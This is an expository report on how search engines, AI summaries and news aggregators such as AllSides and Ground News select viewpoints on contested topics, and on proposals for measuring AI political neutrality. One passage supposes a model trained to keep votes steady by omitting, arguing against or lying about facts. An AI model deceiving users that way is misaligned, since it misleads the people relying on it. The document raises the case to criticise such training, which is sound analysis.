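# Presenting several viewpoints on contested topics in AI search and summaries

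## How search engines and AI summaries choose which viewpoints people see

Search engines, news aggregators and chatbots all answer contested questions. Someone in the United States who asks whether the government should provide universal health care may get a page of links, a group of news articles from outlets of different political leanings, or a few paragraphs of AI-generated text. Far more has been published on the question than any of these can include, so each system has to choose what to show, and that choice determines which viewpoints the reader sees. Researchers, companies and publishers disagree about how these systems should choose. Most of the evidence comes from the United States.

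A contested topic is a question on which sizeable groups disagree, because of values, disputed facts or both. A viewpoint is a position on a contested topic together with the reasons its holders give. A text's stance is only whether it supports, opposes or is neutral towards a stated claim. An economist who fears higher taxes and a patient who fears longer waits may both oppose universal health care, so they share a stance but hold different viewpoints. Researchers often count stances because stances are easier to label than viewpoints. In *Navigating the Thin Line*, Cau and Tintarev (2024) reduced a seven-point scale, from "strongly opposing" to "strongly supporting", to against, neutral and supporting. A page of results can be balanced on a scale like this and still omit the patient's reason.

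An AI summary is text that a language model (a program trained on a very large amount of text to generate text) writes from several sources, and that appears above those sources or in place of them. The best-known example is Google's AI Overviews, which appear at the top of many results pages and have over 2.5 billion monthly users, according to Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, found an overview on about 18% of the searches that a panel of 900 US adults made in March 2025. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, found one on about 42% of searches in early 2026, though their volunteers were active desktop users from a paid-survey site, so some of the difference may come from who took part. Overviews also appeared on 93.8%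 of the political searches in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, in which Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) asked Google about current members of Congress and the runners-up in their last elections.

### One question through three systems

Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, built small versions of two of these systems for an experiment, with universal health care as one of the topics. For each topic they collected 47 documents, of which 18 supported the proposal, 20 opposed it and 9 were neutral. Some participants typed a query and got a ranked list showing each article's title and first 200 characters, which they could click to read more. Others used a chat system based on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model writes an answer from documents the system has fetched. This system searched the same documents for passages close in meaning to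 the query, then added them and the conversation so far to the instructions for OpenAI's GPT-4, which wrote the reply. Google says its AI Overviews work in a similar way, using its ordinary search ranking to fetch documents.

AllSides, a US company that rates the political leaning of news outlets, relies on editors for its news page, which groups articles about the same story from outlets that lean different ways. According to *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (2026), which uses an archive of these groups as test data, a team of news specialists from across the political spectrum decides which articles belong together and which way each one leans.

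Sharma and colleagues balanced their documents by hand. Nobody does that for the open web, where a viewpoint can drop out at any of five steps: query wording, retrieval, ranking, writing and citation.

### Where a viewpoint can drop out

A user's search term can exclude a viewpoint before the system selects any results. "Benefits of universal health care" and "universal health care tax increase" will bring up different pages, and people tend to type the one that suits what they already think. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, asked 768 people for their beliefs on six topics, such as nuclear energy and crime rates, and then for the search term they would use. An assistant who did not know the hypotheses rated each term. Most terms were neutral, and the share that leaned one way ranged from 9% for crime rates to 34%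 for the economic impact of the coronavirus. The direction of the terms correlated weakly with prior belief on every topic (0.13 to 0.24). The correlation was stronger (0.34) among 713 other people, who each picked a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of that group said they had worded the search to confirm a belief, so most of the effect seems to be unintentional.

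Chat systems may make this worse. For each participant, Sharma and colleagues subtracted the share of queries that went against the person's prior attitude from the share that agreed with it. The difference averaged about 1.5 percentage points with the ranked list and 15 to 16 points with the chat systems. The study had only 115 participants.

Google's system also uses a model to generate several related queries and searches for them at the same time, a technique Google calls query fan-out. In Google's example, a question about a lawn full of weeds might lead to searches for "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". On health care, fan-out could bring in an opposing argument that the user didn't ask for, or it could produce several queries that all share the user's slant.

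Trivial changes to a query's wording also affect which sources appear. Grossman and colleagues made cosmetic edits to 200 queries, such as "what's" for "what is", and compared the sources listed for the original and edited versions. They scored similarity from 0 to 1, with more weight on the top of the list. For AI Overviews, the score was 0.69 when the same query was run twice and 0.49 when it was edited. For ordinary Google results, the scores were 0.86 and 0.74. The text of the overviews differed more when their sources differed more. On a news page, the editors' choice of story takes the place of the query. A health care bill in Congress gets a page, but the general question of health care may not get one in a month without a bill.

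Retrieval narrows the web to a small set of candidate pages, and some pages are excluded before this step. Google is testing a control that lets site owners keep their pages out of its AI search features. Grossman and colleagues found that Google's Gemini model never cited 21 popular publishers in their tests, including The New York Times, the BBC and Reuters. All 21 block the crawler setting that controls whether Gemini may use their pages.

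The number of documents retrieved also affects which viewpoints people see. *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives* (2024) reports that sets of five retrieved documents did not cover the range of viewpoints. With the best combination of search method and document collection, the top 100 documents contained every viewpoint for 83.1% of the questions, and for those questions, collecting them all took 17.8 documents on average. AI Overviews in Grossman and colleagues' sample cited about nine sources. Commercial search in 2026 is probably better than the methods tested, so 17.8 is a rough guide at most, but the result suggests that a short list of relevant pages will often miss a viewpoint.

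However, *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) found less than 50% overlap between the links in AI Overviews and Google's top ten ordinary results, and concluded that generative search broadens the set of sources consulted. This benefits websites that ordinary search ranks low, but it does not necessarily add viewpoints, since different websites can make the same argument.

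Ranking can hide a viewpoint without removing any results. Cau and Tintarev took 40 search results on each of three topics, including school uniforms, and spread them over four pages in different orders. They scored each order on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means that supporting and opposing results balance. Among the orders that favoured supporters, the mildest group averaged 0.09 and the strongest 0.35, though both used the same 40 results. According to a figure that Grossman and colleagues cite, users make over 97% of their clicks on the first page of results, so few will read an argument that first appears on page two. A news page that reserves a place for each political leaning avoids this problem, but viewpoints within each leaning still compete for that place. One article on the right has to represent both conservatives who want a smaller Medicare and those who want to leave it alone.

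Only AI summaries involve a writing step. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) points out that in retrieval-augmented generation, the more faithfully a model follows the documents it receives, the more likely its answer is to reproduce their mix of stances. If the documents are one-sided, a faithful summary will be one-sided too, even though every sentence has a source.

The model also draws on its sources unevenly. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Bubbles*, split AI-written answers into single factual statements and used a second model to test which cited pages supported each one. In AI Overviews, pages with a negative tone scored 13.8 percentage points below the average source for the same answer. Articles attacking either universal health care or the present system could therefore have less influence on an answer. But Huang and colleagues did not measure ideology, and a page may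 score low only because it has little to do with the question.

Tone can affect how settled a debate looks, even when a summary includes both sides. Huang and colleagues found 60% less tentative language ("maybe", "perhaps") in AI Overviews than in answers that an OpenAI model wrote without searching. Because this compares two companies' systems, it does not prove that the overviews dropped doubts expressed in their sources. Grossman and colleagues found a more direct sign when they put 1,000 debate questions to Google. Of the AI Overviews returned, 33.4% opened with a yes or a no, compared with 5.6% of Gemini's replies. These overviews may still present the opposing case, but only after giving the reader an answer.

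Readers can use citations to find what a summary left out, but only if the citations are visible. Google highlights up to three sources beside an AI Overview on a desktop browser, but on a phone it may show none until the user taps for more. Citations can also make a summary seem to cover more viewpoints than it does. Huang and colleagues found that AI Overviews cited forums and social media such as Reddit and Quora fairly often, but these pages scored 22.1 percentage points below the average source in how much of the answer they supported. A reader who sees a patients' forum among the links on health care might reasonably assume that the summary includes the patients' arguments.

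### Why a summary raises the stakes

People using a ranked list can open two articles and compare them, but readers of an AI summary get a comparison the system has already made, and few of them check it. Chapekis and colleagues found that on pages with an AI Overview, people clicked a cited source in about 1% of visits and an ordinary result in 8%. On pages without an overview, people clicked an ordinary result in 15% of visits.

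Those figures are observational, and overviews might appear mostly on the kinds of query that need no click. In an experiment that addresses this problem, Agarwal and Sen gave over 1,000 US volunteers a browser extension and randomly assigned them to ordinary Google search or a version in which the extension hid every overview. In their revised figures, an overview reduced clicks on ordinary links by 39.8% and increased searches with no click by 34.5%.

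Not everyone compared sources carefully before AI summaries appeared. Chapekis and colleagues found that even when a search page had no AI overview, 85% of visits led to no click on a result. A list of results mostly gives people the chance to compare sources, along with a glimpse of several headlines by different people. A summary replaces those headlines with a single account. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) found, in an experiment with 2,004 participants, that readers' attitudes moved towards the stance of the summary they saw.

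### Values and facts, leaning and reliability

Most contested topics involve disagreements about both values and facts. In health care, for example, people disagree about whether a government owes its citizens care, which is a question of values, and whether a particular plan would raise total health spending, which is a question of fact. Evidence can help answer the second question even if it cannot settle it. Leung and Urminsky note that Americans now divide over facts as well as over policy. Giving viewpoints equal space is easier to defend for values than for facts, because on a factual question it can produce false balance, which means presenting viewpoints as more evenly supported than the evidence warrants.

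Political leaning is also separate from reliability. Bias ratings place outlets or articles on a left-to-right scale, while credibility ratings indicate how reliable an outlet is, whatever its politics. Even a perfect split between left-leaning and right-leaning sources therefore wouldn't show whether any of them were accurate. Grossman and colleagues used credibility ratings for their queries about politicians and found medium or low ratings for 11.4% of the sources in AI Overviews, 15.0% in Gemini's replies and 10.6% in ordinary results. Only about half of the sources had ratings, and the figures for AI Overviews and ordinary results are close. Credibility ratings also don't measure whether the sources leaned left or right.

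### Selective exposure and filter bubbles

People tend to choose information that agrees with what they already think, a habit called selective exposure. The writer Eli Pariser coined the term "filter bubble" for what happens when personalisation and algorithmic filtering show a person mostly agreeable material and other viewpoints stop appearing. The two can work together. For example, Google lets users pick "preferred sources" that then appear more prominently in AI Overviews, so a reader's selective exposure also influences what the algorithm shows.

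Researchers disagree about how common filter bubbles are. Sharma and colleagues review critics' arguments that selective exposure is rarer in practice than the theory predicts, that some people seek out opposing views, and that the amount of material on the web makes those views easier to find. Leung and Urminsky's work on search terms shifts the argument somewhat, because the effect they describe does not depend on personalisation. A search engine that treats every user identically will still return different pages to people who type different words.

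### Three positions

One position is that systems should show labelled viewpoints side by side, as AllSides does for news, and let readers judge. Another is that they should write a single answer that every side accepts as a fair account of its view. A third is that they should give each viewpoint space in proportion to the evidence for it.

All three positions need someone to decide which viewpoints count. *Search Plurality* (2025) points out that a search design that promotes diverse viewpoints has to include some and exclude others. It proposes giving prominence to underrepresented communities and no endorsement to conspiracy theorists, but people will disagree about who belongs in which group. The positions also rest on different guesses about how lopsided AI answers on contested topics are now, and whether a system can find the viewpoints on a question and summarise them in terms their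 holders would recognise. The least certain guesses are about whether a different mix of viewpoints changes what people read and believe, and whether labels help them judge sources or only tell them which ones to skip.

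## The case for showing labelled sides and letting readers judge

The case for labelled sides begins with the claim that every source has a slant. "Unbiased news doesn't exist," Julie Mastrine, who oversees bias ratings at AllSides, told Poynter (2021), a US journalism institute. She doesn't count this as a fault, since everyone has a bias, journalists included, but she objects to news organisations that hide theirs. Readers can allow for a column's slant if they know it comes from the left, but may adopt its point of view without examining it if they take it for neutral reporting. AllSides goes further, saying that bias is dangerous only when an outlet hides it and passes it off as unbiased truth.

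The other half of the case is that readers should weigh the viewpoints themselves. John Gable, AllSides' chief executive and co-founder, worked on Republican campaigns and then at Netscape, the early web browser company. He blames search engines and social media algorithms for manipulating how people think. AllSides has complained about search since it launched, when it pointed out in a post that a Google search on a controversial issue puts the most popular pages at the top. In the Columbia Journalism Review article *Bias Busters* (2025), Gable argues that truth does not solve the problem of misinformation, because human psychology and people's ability to talk to each other matter at least as much. On this view, a correct answer may achieve little if half its readers distrust whoever wrote it.

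AllSides argues in its editorial philosophy that anyone with the power to restrict more than explicit calls to violence will end up suppressing valid ideas they dislike. Anyone who accepts this argument has reason to be wary of a single AI answer too, since its designers have to decide what to leave out. CJR describes one alternative, a browser extension called Freespoke that sorts search results by political leaning.

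Mastrine adds that the public wants this. In a 2022 Pew Research Center poll, which CJR cites, 76% of US adults said journalists should always strive to give every side equal coverage, compared with 44% of journalists. She concludes that readers just want to decide for themselves. Her conclusion goes further than the poll, because people can want reporters to cover every side equally without wanting to compare several labelled reports themselves. The question, as CJR words it, also doesn't separate disputes about values from disputes about facts. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who founded FactCheck.org, says in CJR's *The Business of Balance* (2025) that people who ask for unbiased news really want news that fits their own biases.

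### How AllSides rates an outlet

AllSides puts each outlet or writer into one of five categories: Left, Lean Left, Center, Lean Right or Right. By November 2025 it had rated 2,400 outlets and social media influencers, according to AllSides' *We Rated Our Own Bias* (2025). It also gives each outlet a score from −6 (farthest left) to +6 (farthest right). Center covers scores between −1 and +1, while Left starts at −3 and Right at +3. AllSides gives the example of Reuters, whose score of −0.8 put it just inside Center.

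Most of these numbers come from an editorial review, a blind survey or both. An editorial review uses a panel of six to nine people, with equal numbers from the left, center and right, who placed themselves using AllSides' own quiz. As AllSides describes it, each panellist first reads the outlet alone, going back as far as six months, and forms a private opinion based on its word choice, photos, choice and placement of stories, and omissions. The panellists then meet to compare opinions and try to persuade each other, after which each gives the outlet a number.

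AllSides averages the panellists' numbers within each political group, then averages the three results. If the left-leaning panellists average −1, the center −2 and the right-leaning −4.5, the outlet scores −2.5, which is Lean Left. Grouping matters only when the groups differ in size, because it stops the largest from dominating. The panel can change the calculated number if everyone present agrees.

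Panellists have no scoring rubric. AllSides argues that fixed weights would introduce their own bias, and gives the example of an article with a neutral photo (0 out of 10 for bias) and a wildly sensational headline (8 out of 10). The average would be 4, or moderate bias, although most readers would think the headline mattered far more than the photo. This is a reasonable complaint about averaging, but without a rubric an outsider can't repeat the review and check that it gives the same answer. A newer version, which AllSides (2026) introduced in February, is easier to follow. Six reviewers separately rate 15 headlines and 7 full articles, drawn at random from several days of the outlet's homepage.

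In a blind survey, AllSides removes the branding from an outlet's headlines and articles and asks members of the public to rate them for bias on an 11-point scale. Hiding the name keeps people from rating the outlet's reputation instead of its content. AllSides averages the ratings within each political group, then combines the groups. It acknowledges that respondents see only a small sample, without photos. When Poynter looked into the method in 2020, AllSides was recruiting unpaid readers through its newsletter, website and social media, then adjusting the results to match the country's political make-up. That adjustment corrects for too many liberals or conservatives, but people who volunteer to rate news bias probably also differ from other Americans in ways it doesn't correct for.

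If an outlet has had both kinds of review, AllSides generally averages them, and older reviews count for less. A review keeps its full weight for seven months, then drops to 55% at 15 months and 10% at two years. Visitors to the site can vote on whether they agree with a rating. Their votes don't change the rating, but heavy disagreement can lead to another review. AllSides says it is not unusual for more than half of voters to disagree with a rating, although the ratings they suggest instead often average out close to it.

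Like other bias ratings, AllSides' ratings don't measure accuracy. Its *News Curation Principles* states, "We rate the perspective of sources, not their credibility or accuracy." An outlet could publish false stories and still be rated Center, as long as people across the spectrum saw no political slant in them. AllSides also doesn't think a bias rating can itself be accurate. It holds that bias is subjective and that its ratings reflect the average judgement of Americans.

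### Inside a Headline Roundup

AllSides uses the ratings to assemble Headline Roundups, the groups of articles on its news page. A roundup typically has three articles under a short summary. Some show how outlets covered the day's main news, others bring together conflicting reports of the facts, and others collect a range of opinions. AllSides (2026) says its editors try to compare news with news and opinion with opinion, and avoid letting a single outlier represent a whole side. If one side has ignored a story, they may publish a "lopsided" roundup without that side and describe the gap in coverage.

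AllSides rotates the order of the three articles. Otherwise the left would always come first and get more readers, and people could skim the page assuming they knew what each side would say. The editors don't usually check facts. If a story in the feed turns out to be false, AllSides posts later articles that contradict or correct it, which helps only readers who come back.

AllSides' *Trump's Approval Rating Hits New Low Amid Concerns Over Economy, Iran War* is a roundup from October 2026, about two weeks before the midterm elections. It features The New York Times (Lean Left), The Hill (Center) and Fox News Digital (Right). The Times focuses on President Trump's approval rating and, in its opening sentence, attributes it to broad disapproval of how he has handled the economy, the war in Iran and high gas prices. The Hill opens with almost no interpretation of the same poll, reporting that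 36% approve strongly or somewhat, 59% disapprove, and the rest are unsure or didn't answer.

Fox's headline is about cost-of-living concerns weighing on Republicans in the midterms and doesn't mention Trump. The article opens with the general rule that the party in power is vulnerable when voters are unhappy with the economy and the president, then lists voters' economic worries. Six in ten voters put the cost of living first. The excerpt on AllSides doesn't mention Iran.

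A reader comparing the three can see that the Times treats the poll mainly as a verdict on the president and Fox mainly as an economic problem for the party. Framing doesn't explain all of the difference, because Fox was reporting its own survey. None of the three excerpts explains why 36% of likely voters approve of Trump, and a reader couldn't tell that from the labels. The roundup covers the left, center and right of the media, but all three accounts are about his unpopularity, and his supporters' viewpoint is missing.

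The summary at the top makes some of the comparison for the reader, for instance by pointing out that the Times added figures on the Democrats' improving image. According to the summary, outlets on the right highlighted cost-of-living concerns "growing within the Republican Party", but the Fox excerpt is about voters in general and how their worries could hurt Republican candidates. This may be a misreading of the kind people usually worry about in AI summaries, though AllSides credits this summary to its human staff.

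### AI drafts, the Bias Checker and AllStances

AllSides sometimes uses AI for these summaries. *How the AllSides News Team Uses AI* (Gable and Brechter, 2025), co-written by editor-in-chief Henry Brechter, explains that editors occasionally have the company's own tools select articles and write a first draft, which an editor then checks and revises. AllSides adds a line to the page to tell readers when this has happened. It has also written a disclosure for summaries that no human has reviewed, though it was not publishing any at the time.

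The Bias Checker, launched in 2024, extends ratings from outlets to single articles. A user pastes in a link and gets an estimated rating, an analysis and examples of possibly biased text. The tool was built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. AllSides says it calibrated the tool to agree with its human reviewers, but its announcement gives no figure for how often they agree.

AllSides published an essay by Lydia Clove, a high school student who tried the tool on several articles for a class assignment. Clove thought most of the overall ratings were about right but found odd errors in the detailed analysis. The tool flagged partisan quotations that a newsletter had included to show what each side was saying. It flagged a sentence as opinion presented as fact, although the sentence began by calling the idea a personal belief. It also found bias in an advertisement for an online grocery store. AllSides says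 it has since upgraded the tool to fix these problems. One student's test can't establish an error rate, but a tool that mistakes quotations for the author's own words would do worst on the articles that quote the most sides.

AllStances is the more ambitious project, and it grew out of dissatisfaction inside the company. Brechter told CJR in late 2025 that he and many readers found the current system "too confined to the left/right binary". AllSides was developing AllStances with digital tools from the Society Library, a nonprofit. It would use AI to gather the stances on an issue, "maybe ten max", along with research, history and precedent. These stances would be closer to full viewpoints than to positions for or against. Brechter also wondered whether AllStances should be able to argue for "the most horrible things you can imagine".

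AllStances, a planned system that would address one of the main criticisms of AllSides, does not appear to have launched. In September 2026, the news and ratings menus on an ordinary AllSides news page, *Donald Trump to establish AI Force to manage tech as anxieties mount* (2026), included the Bias Checker but not AllStances.

### Ground News

Ground News applies the same idea with far more automation. It collects articles from more than 40,000 outlets and, according to CJR, publishes about 30,000 AI summaries a day. A reader first sees a headline with no outlet attached, a few AI-written bullet points and a graph of how many left, center and right outlets covered the story. The articles are further down. The AI also compares how the sides covered an event. In an example from Inklings News, a student newspaper, right-leaning articles discussed how Elon Musk's experience running companies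 could help the Pentagon, while left-leaning articles discussed his possible conflicts of interest.

CJR looked at a story about Florida ending its school vaccine mandates. Ground News had found 69 articles, of which 55% came from outlets in the center, 37% from the left and 5% from the right. Those percentages show how coverage was split politically, but they contain no information about vaccines. Ground News also has factuality scores for outlets, but only paying subscribers can see them, so most readers get only the political labels.

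Ground News takes its labels from AllSides, Ad Fontes Media and Media Bias/Fact Check, which use different methods. Alice Sheehan, AllSides' chief operating officer, told CJR that Ground News uses the company's ratings without formal permission or payment. Ad Fontes said Ground News pays for its ratings, and Media Bias/Fact Check said it had no agreement with Ground News. Ground News declined to discuss its business arrangements.

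### Objections and replies

Brechter's complaint about the left/right binary is also the most common objection from outside. In December 2025, for example, AllSides moved The Bulwark, a political site, from Lean Right all the way to Left. The three articles it cites as examples all criticise Trump or his administration. The reviewers may well have been right that most Americans would now see such articles as left-wing. But a conservative who thinks Trump has betrayed conservatism and a progressive who wants higher taxes could get the same label, and a reader looking for a range of viewpoints would want to tell them apart.

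AllSides replies that its editors also look for other divisions, such as secular and religious, or nationalist and globalist. This can improve the choice of articles, but the labels still place them only on a left-to-right scale. Review panels can also miss viewpoints, and AllSides concedes that one might include a centrist and a traditionalist conservative but no libertarian. More categories would help, but AllSides would still have to decide which views to exclude, as it already does by avoiding content that advocates slavery, genocide or violence against people because of their identity.

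An outlet's rating may also be wrong for a particular article. Reviewers of The Bulwark noted that its bias varied from one article to the next, and a Right-rated outlet can publish a neutral report on a poll. AllSides partly addresses this by rating some opinion pages and individual writers separately. It rates The New York Times' news section Lean Left and its opinion section Left, even though some of the opinion writers are conservative. In a roundup, human editors also choose each article, so they can avoid one that obviously doesn't fit its label. An automated service at the scale of Ground News has no such check, and a tool that rates individual articles would need to be more reliable than the Bias Checker that Clove tested.

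Critics also ask who checks the companies that assign the ratings. Joan Donovan, a journalism professor at Boston University, told CJR that some of these companies act as "a referee in a game that has very few rules". AllSides publishes the political leaning of its staff and rates itself. In a 2025 blind survey, 458 people gave it an average rating of −0.42, which is Center. Its roundups from the first half of that year drew 36% of their sources from the left, 30% from the center and 34% from the right. This openness is useful, but AllSides ran both tests itself, and the second depends on its own ratings. If those ratings place the center too far to one side, a page that AllSides counts as balanced would be off by the same amount. Two experts, Kelly McBride and Tim Groeling, gave more independent support when they praised the company's stated methods to Poynter, but their praise doesn't show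 that the results are accurate.

"Center" is also a position, and it depends on who is judging. AllSides defines it by what Americans across the political spectrum perceive now, so the same article could be rated differently in another country or decade. Mastrine told Poynter that people often wrongly think center means better. She said center outlets may omit important stories or get things wrong, and that people should read across the spectrum instead.

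The company's own products make that advice harder to follow. AllSides sells newsrooms a bias audit. Those that pass get a "Balance Certification" and, according to AllSides' *What do Americans want from their news*, a "Certified Balanced" mark in the company's public list of ratings. AllSides says every certified outlet is rated Center, though not every Center outlet is certified. A reader could reasonably take that as a sign that Center is better.

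Certification also gives news organisations a commercial reason to want a particular rating from a company they pay. CJR reports that AllSides now gets most of its revenue from services for clients such as Newsweek, the Associated Press and Axel Springer, the German owner of Politico. AllSides replies that it has several sources of income, so no single group can control it, and that it doesn't let funders affect the integrity of its work. Blind surveys offer some protection because participants don't know which outlet they are rating, but panellists usually do know and can override the calculated score. Neither CJR article reports a case in which a payment changed a rating.

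It matters more because the company needs the money. Sheehan told CJR in 2025 that AllSides was not yet profitable, and Gable has put in millions of dollars of his own. AllSides has also raised money from many small investors. P2PMarketData, which tracks crowdfunding, recorded $254,487 from 467 investors in 2024, and Gable counted over 700 investors by April 2026, with an average investment of $550. AllSides argues that this protects it from investors with a partisan agenda. According to its *Ownership Information*, however, the three co-founders held a majority of the company and all its board seats as of late 2023. They differ politically, though, with Gable leaning right, Scott McDonald in the center and Joan Blades on the left. Business may also be improving, since AllSides reported that its revenue in January 2026 was more than half its total for 2025.

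Even with perfect labels, readers would have to weigh the viewpoints themselves. Groeling, a communications professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, doubted that many would consult a bias chart, because "most people don't care enough about news". McBride, an expert on journalism ethics, worried instead that people would rely on the charts too much and put more faith in some outlets than they deserve. She would rather readers knew about the quality of an outlet's reporting and editing. AllSides can answer Groeling with the roundup, which collects the coverage for readers and takes a few minutes to read. It has less of an answer to McBride, because when two outlets disagree about a fact, the labels show which way each one leans but not which one is right.

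## The case for one answer that every side accepts as fair

A page of labelled articles leaves the reader to compare them. A system could instead write the comparison itself, provided people on each side agree that it represents them fairly. Jonathan Stray, a senior scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at the University of California, Berkeley, argues for this in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025).

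### Why silence and accuracy are not enough

Stray predicts that people will stop reading news articles directly and instead ask AI systems to summarise what they want to know, so these systems will soon be the main source of political information. Some influence on opinion then seems inevitable, and early experiments on chatbots and voting already suggest as much. The open question is which kinds of influence are acceptable.

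Whether a shift in opinion is evidence of bias depends on what caused it. Engineers could train an AI model never to persuade anyone of anything by measuring how people intend to vote before and after a conversation, then adjusting the model until the conversations make no difference. Stray argues that this training treats every change of mind as an error, including one that good reasons would justify. For example, a voter might support a tax plan because she expects to pay less, when the published figures show she would pay more. The model can keep her vote steady by leaving out the figures, arguing against them or lying about them. In 2016, AI safety researchers described the same problem in robotics, where a robot that loses points for any change to its surroundings will also try to stop other people from changing them.

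A rule that AI must say only true things fails for a different reason. A writer can mislead people without making a single false statement. An answer on universal health care could correctly list every country where patients wait a long time and leave out every country where they don't. Stray points out that even the most biased media outlets rarely lie outright. Telling a system to be "objective" doesn't solve this, because someone still has to decide which facts matter most, and no one can settle that from the facts alone.

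Stray therefore turns from truth to fairness between groups, an idea he finds in professional mediation and in Wikipedia's neutrality policy. A mediator doesn't need to decide who is right, but each party has to trust that the process isn't rigged. Stray claims that people with different viewpoints deserve equal respect, not that their viewpoints are equally good. He also has a practical reason, which is that a widely used system has to handle thousands of disputes its designers never thought about, such as which country Nagorno-Karabakh belongs to. According to research he cites, language models answer that question differently in Armenian and Azerbaijani.

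Stray means this as a default, and he accepts that some people will build AI that takes sides. His definition doesn't require a system free of bias, because it tests how people on each side judge an answer, whatever biases went into writing it. His proposal is therefore compatible with the argument Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) make in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, that true neutrality is neither feasible nor always desirable, though developers can approximate it.

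### Maximum equal approval

The test is a survey in which researchers show a draft answer to people on each side of a question and ask whether it fairly represents their view alongside other views, not whether it is the answer they would have liked. Stray calls the share who say yes "approval". The best answer has the highest approval possible with the same percentage on every side. He calls this maximum equal approval.

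Suppose researchers test three drafts on universal health care. Draft A argues for it and mentions taxes in passing, draft B gives the best case for each side, and draft C is so vague that readers learn very little from it.

| Draft | Left approves | Right approves | Gap | Lower figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 35% | 50 points | 35% |
| B | 62% | 60% | 2 points | 60% |
| C | 50% | 50% | none | 50% |

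If both sides must approve equally, only draft C qualifies. If the aim is the highest approval that all sides can reach, the drafts should be ranked by the lower figure in each row, and B wins with 60%. Both the left and the right prefer B to C, so choosing C would be odd.

Stray's 2025 text supports both readings. His definition requires "that the same percentage of each side approves", which favours C. But when he explains how to choose between tested answers, he says to take "the highest approval that all sides can reach simultaneously", which favours B. The second reading fits his purpose better, since he also warns that it is easy to write answers neither side likes.

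His research group has since settled on B. The rule in Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, has two steps. The first discards any answer if another gets higher approval from one side and at least equal approval from the other. The remaining answers form what economists call the Pareto frontier. Both sides approve of draft B more than C, so C is discarded, while A remains because no other draft pleases the left as much. The second step picks the remaining answer with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval, which is B. In symbols, if s₁ and s₂ are the two sides' approval, the rule minimises |s₁ − s₂| over the Pareto frontier.

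With unlimited drafts, the two readings would agree. Small changes of wording can move a little approval from one side to the other, so the frontier should be close to a continuous line, and it can cross the line of equal approval only once. The readings differ because researchers can test only a few drafts. Even the newer rule can then give a strange result. If one draft has 80% approval on the left and 60% on the right, and another has 58% and 61%, the rule picks the second, which lowers approval on the left by 22 points to raise it on the right by one. Comparing each draft's lower figure would pick the first. Stray and colleagues tried both methods on their data and found little difference.

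The best available answer may still be unpopular. Stray asked a small Llama model whether the war in Gaza is a genocide and kept three replies, one leaning towards no, one leaning towards yes and one listing arguments for both. He expected the third to do best, though he didn't survey anyone, and thought the two sides' equal approval rate might be as low as 20% on this question. He based this low figure on the hostile media effect, in which people with strong views tend to see even careful, balanced coverage as biased against them.

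### A test on 20 US issues

Stray and colleagues ran a large test of the definition in 2026, after the White House had ordered government contractors to supply "ideologically neutral" AI. They chose 20 US policy issues that depend on values, including abortion, gun control and health care. For example, they asked about taxing carbon emissions rather than whether the climate is changing.

For each issue, the researchers collected ten questions, nearly all from Reddit posts, ranging from neutral to strongly slanted. Each question got eight answers of about 150 words. Five were the ordinary answers of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta. The researchers instructed OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to write the other three: one for the policy, one against it, and a "balanced" answer that gave each side a paragraph of equal length. The 7,434 participants, all in the United States, stated their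 own position on an issue and then rated an answer without knowing which model had written it. The main measure was how far they agreed with the statement "I approve of this AI response", on a scale from 0 ("strongly disagree") to 1 ("strongly agree").

The balanced answer averaged 0.68 with the more conservative side of each issue and 0.69 with the more liberal side. It was the maximum equal approval answer on 12 of the 20 issues, and no other kind of answer was on more than three. Of the five models, GPT had the widest gap in its ordinary answers, which scored 0.60 with the conservative side and 0.72 with the liberal side. Ordinary answers from xAI's Grok scored 0.60 and 0.61. They were as even as the balanced answer but less popular with both sides, a real counterpart to draft C.

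People gave their highest scores, about 0.75, to answers that argued for their own side. Approval of the balanced answer was less than 10% lower on average, but 26% lower among conservatives on abortion and 14% lower among liberals on moving police funds to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these larger drops to people who object to including the other side at all. One participant wrote "There are not two sides of this coin" about a balanced answer on school vouchers.

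The results are encouraging but modest. On this scale, 0.5 means "neither agree nor disagree" and 0.75 means "agree", so an average of 0.68 indicates weak agreement, not 68% approval. Each answer had only about 19 raters, too few to rank particular texts, so the findings apply only to kinds of answer. Only eight kinds were tested, so nobody knows how much higher approval could go.

### Overton pluralism

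Approval shows whether people accept an answer, but not which viewpoints it contains. Overton pluralism is the aim of including every reasonable viewpoint on a question. A viewpoint counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if large numbers of people agree with it. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues proposed this aim in 2024 and named it after the Overton window, the range of positions that a society treats as acceptable at a given time.

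Wu and Bodhwani (2026) recommend two measures in their survey of the field, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*. Coverage is the share of people's viewpoints that appear in the answer. Validity is the share of viewpoints in the answer that people hold.

Suppose a survey on universal health care finds five viewpoints: the government owes its citizens care, a public system would cost less, taxes would rise too much, waits would grow, and people should be free to keep private insurance. An AI answer presents the viewpoints on the duty of care, taxes and waits, plus a fourth, that hospitals should auction appointments, which has no supporters. The answer includes three of the survey's five viewpoints, so its coverage is 60%. Three of its own four viewpoints match the survey, so its validity is 75%. If the system adds two more viewpoints that nobody holds, coverage stays at 60% but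 validity falls to 50%. An answer that gave only the argument about taxes would score 100% for validity and 20% for coverage, so neither measure is much use alone.

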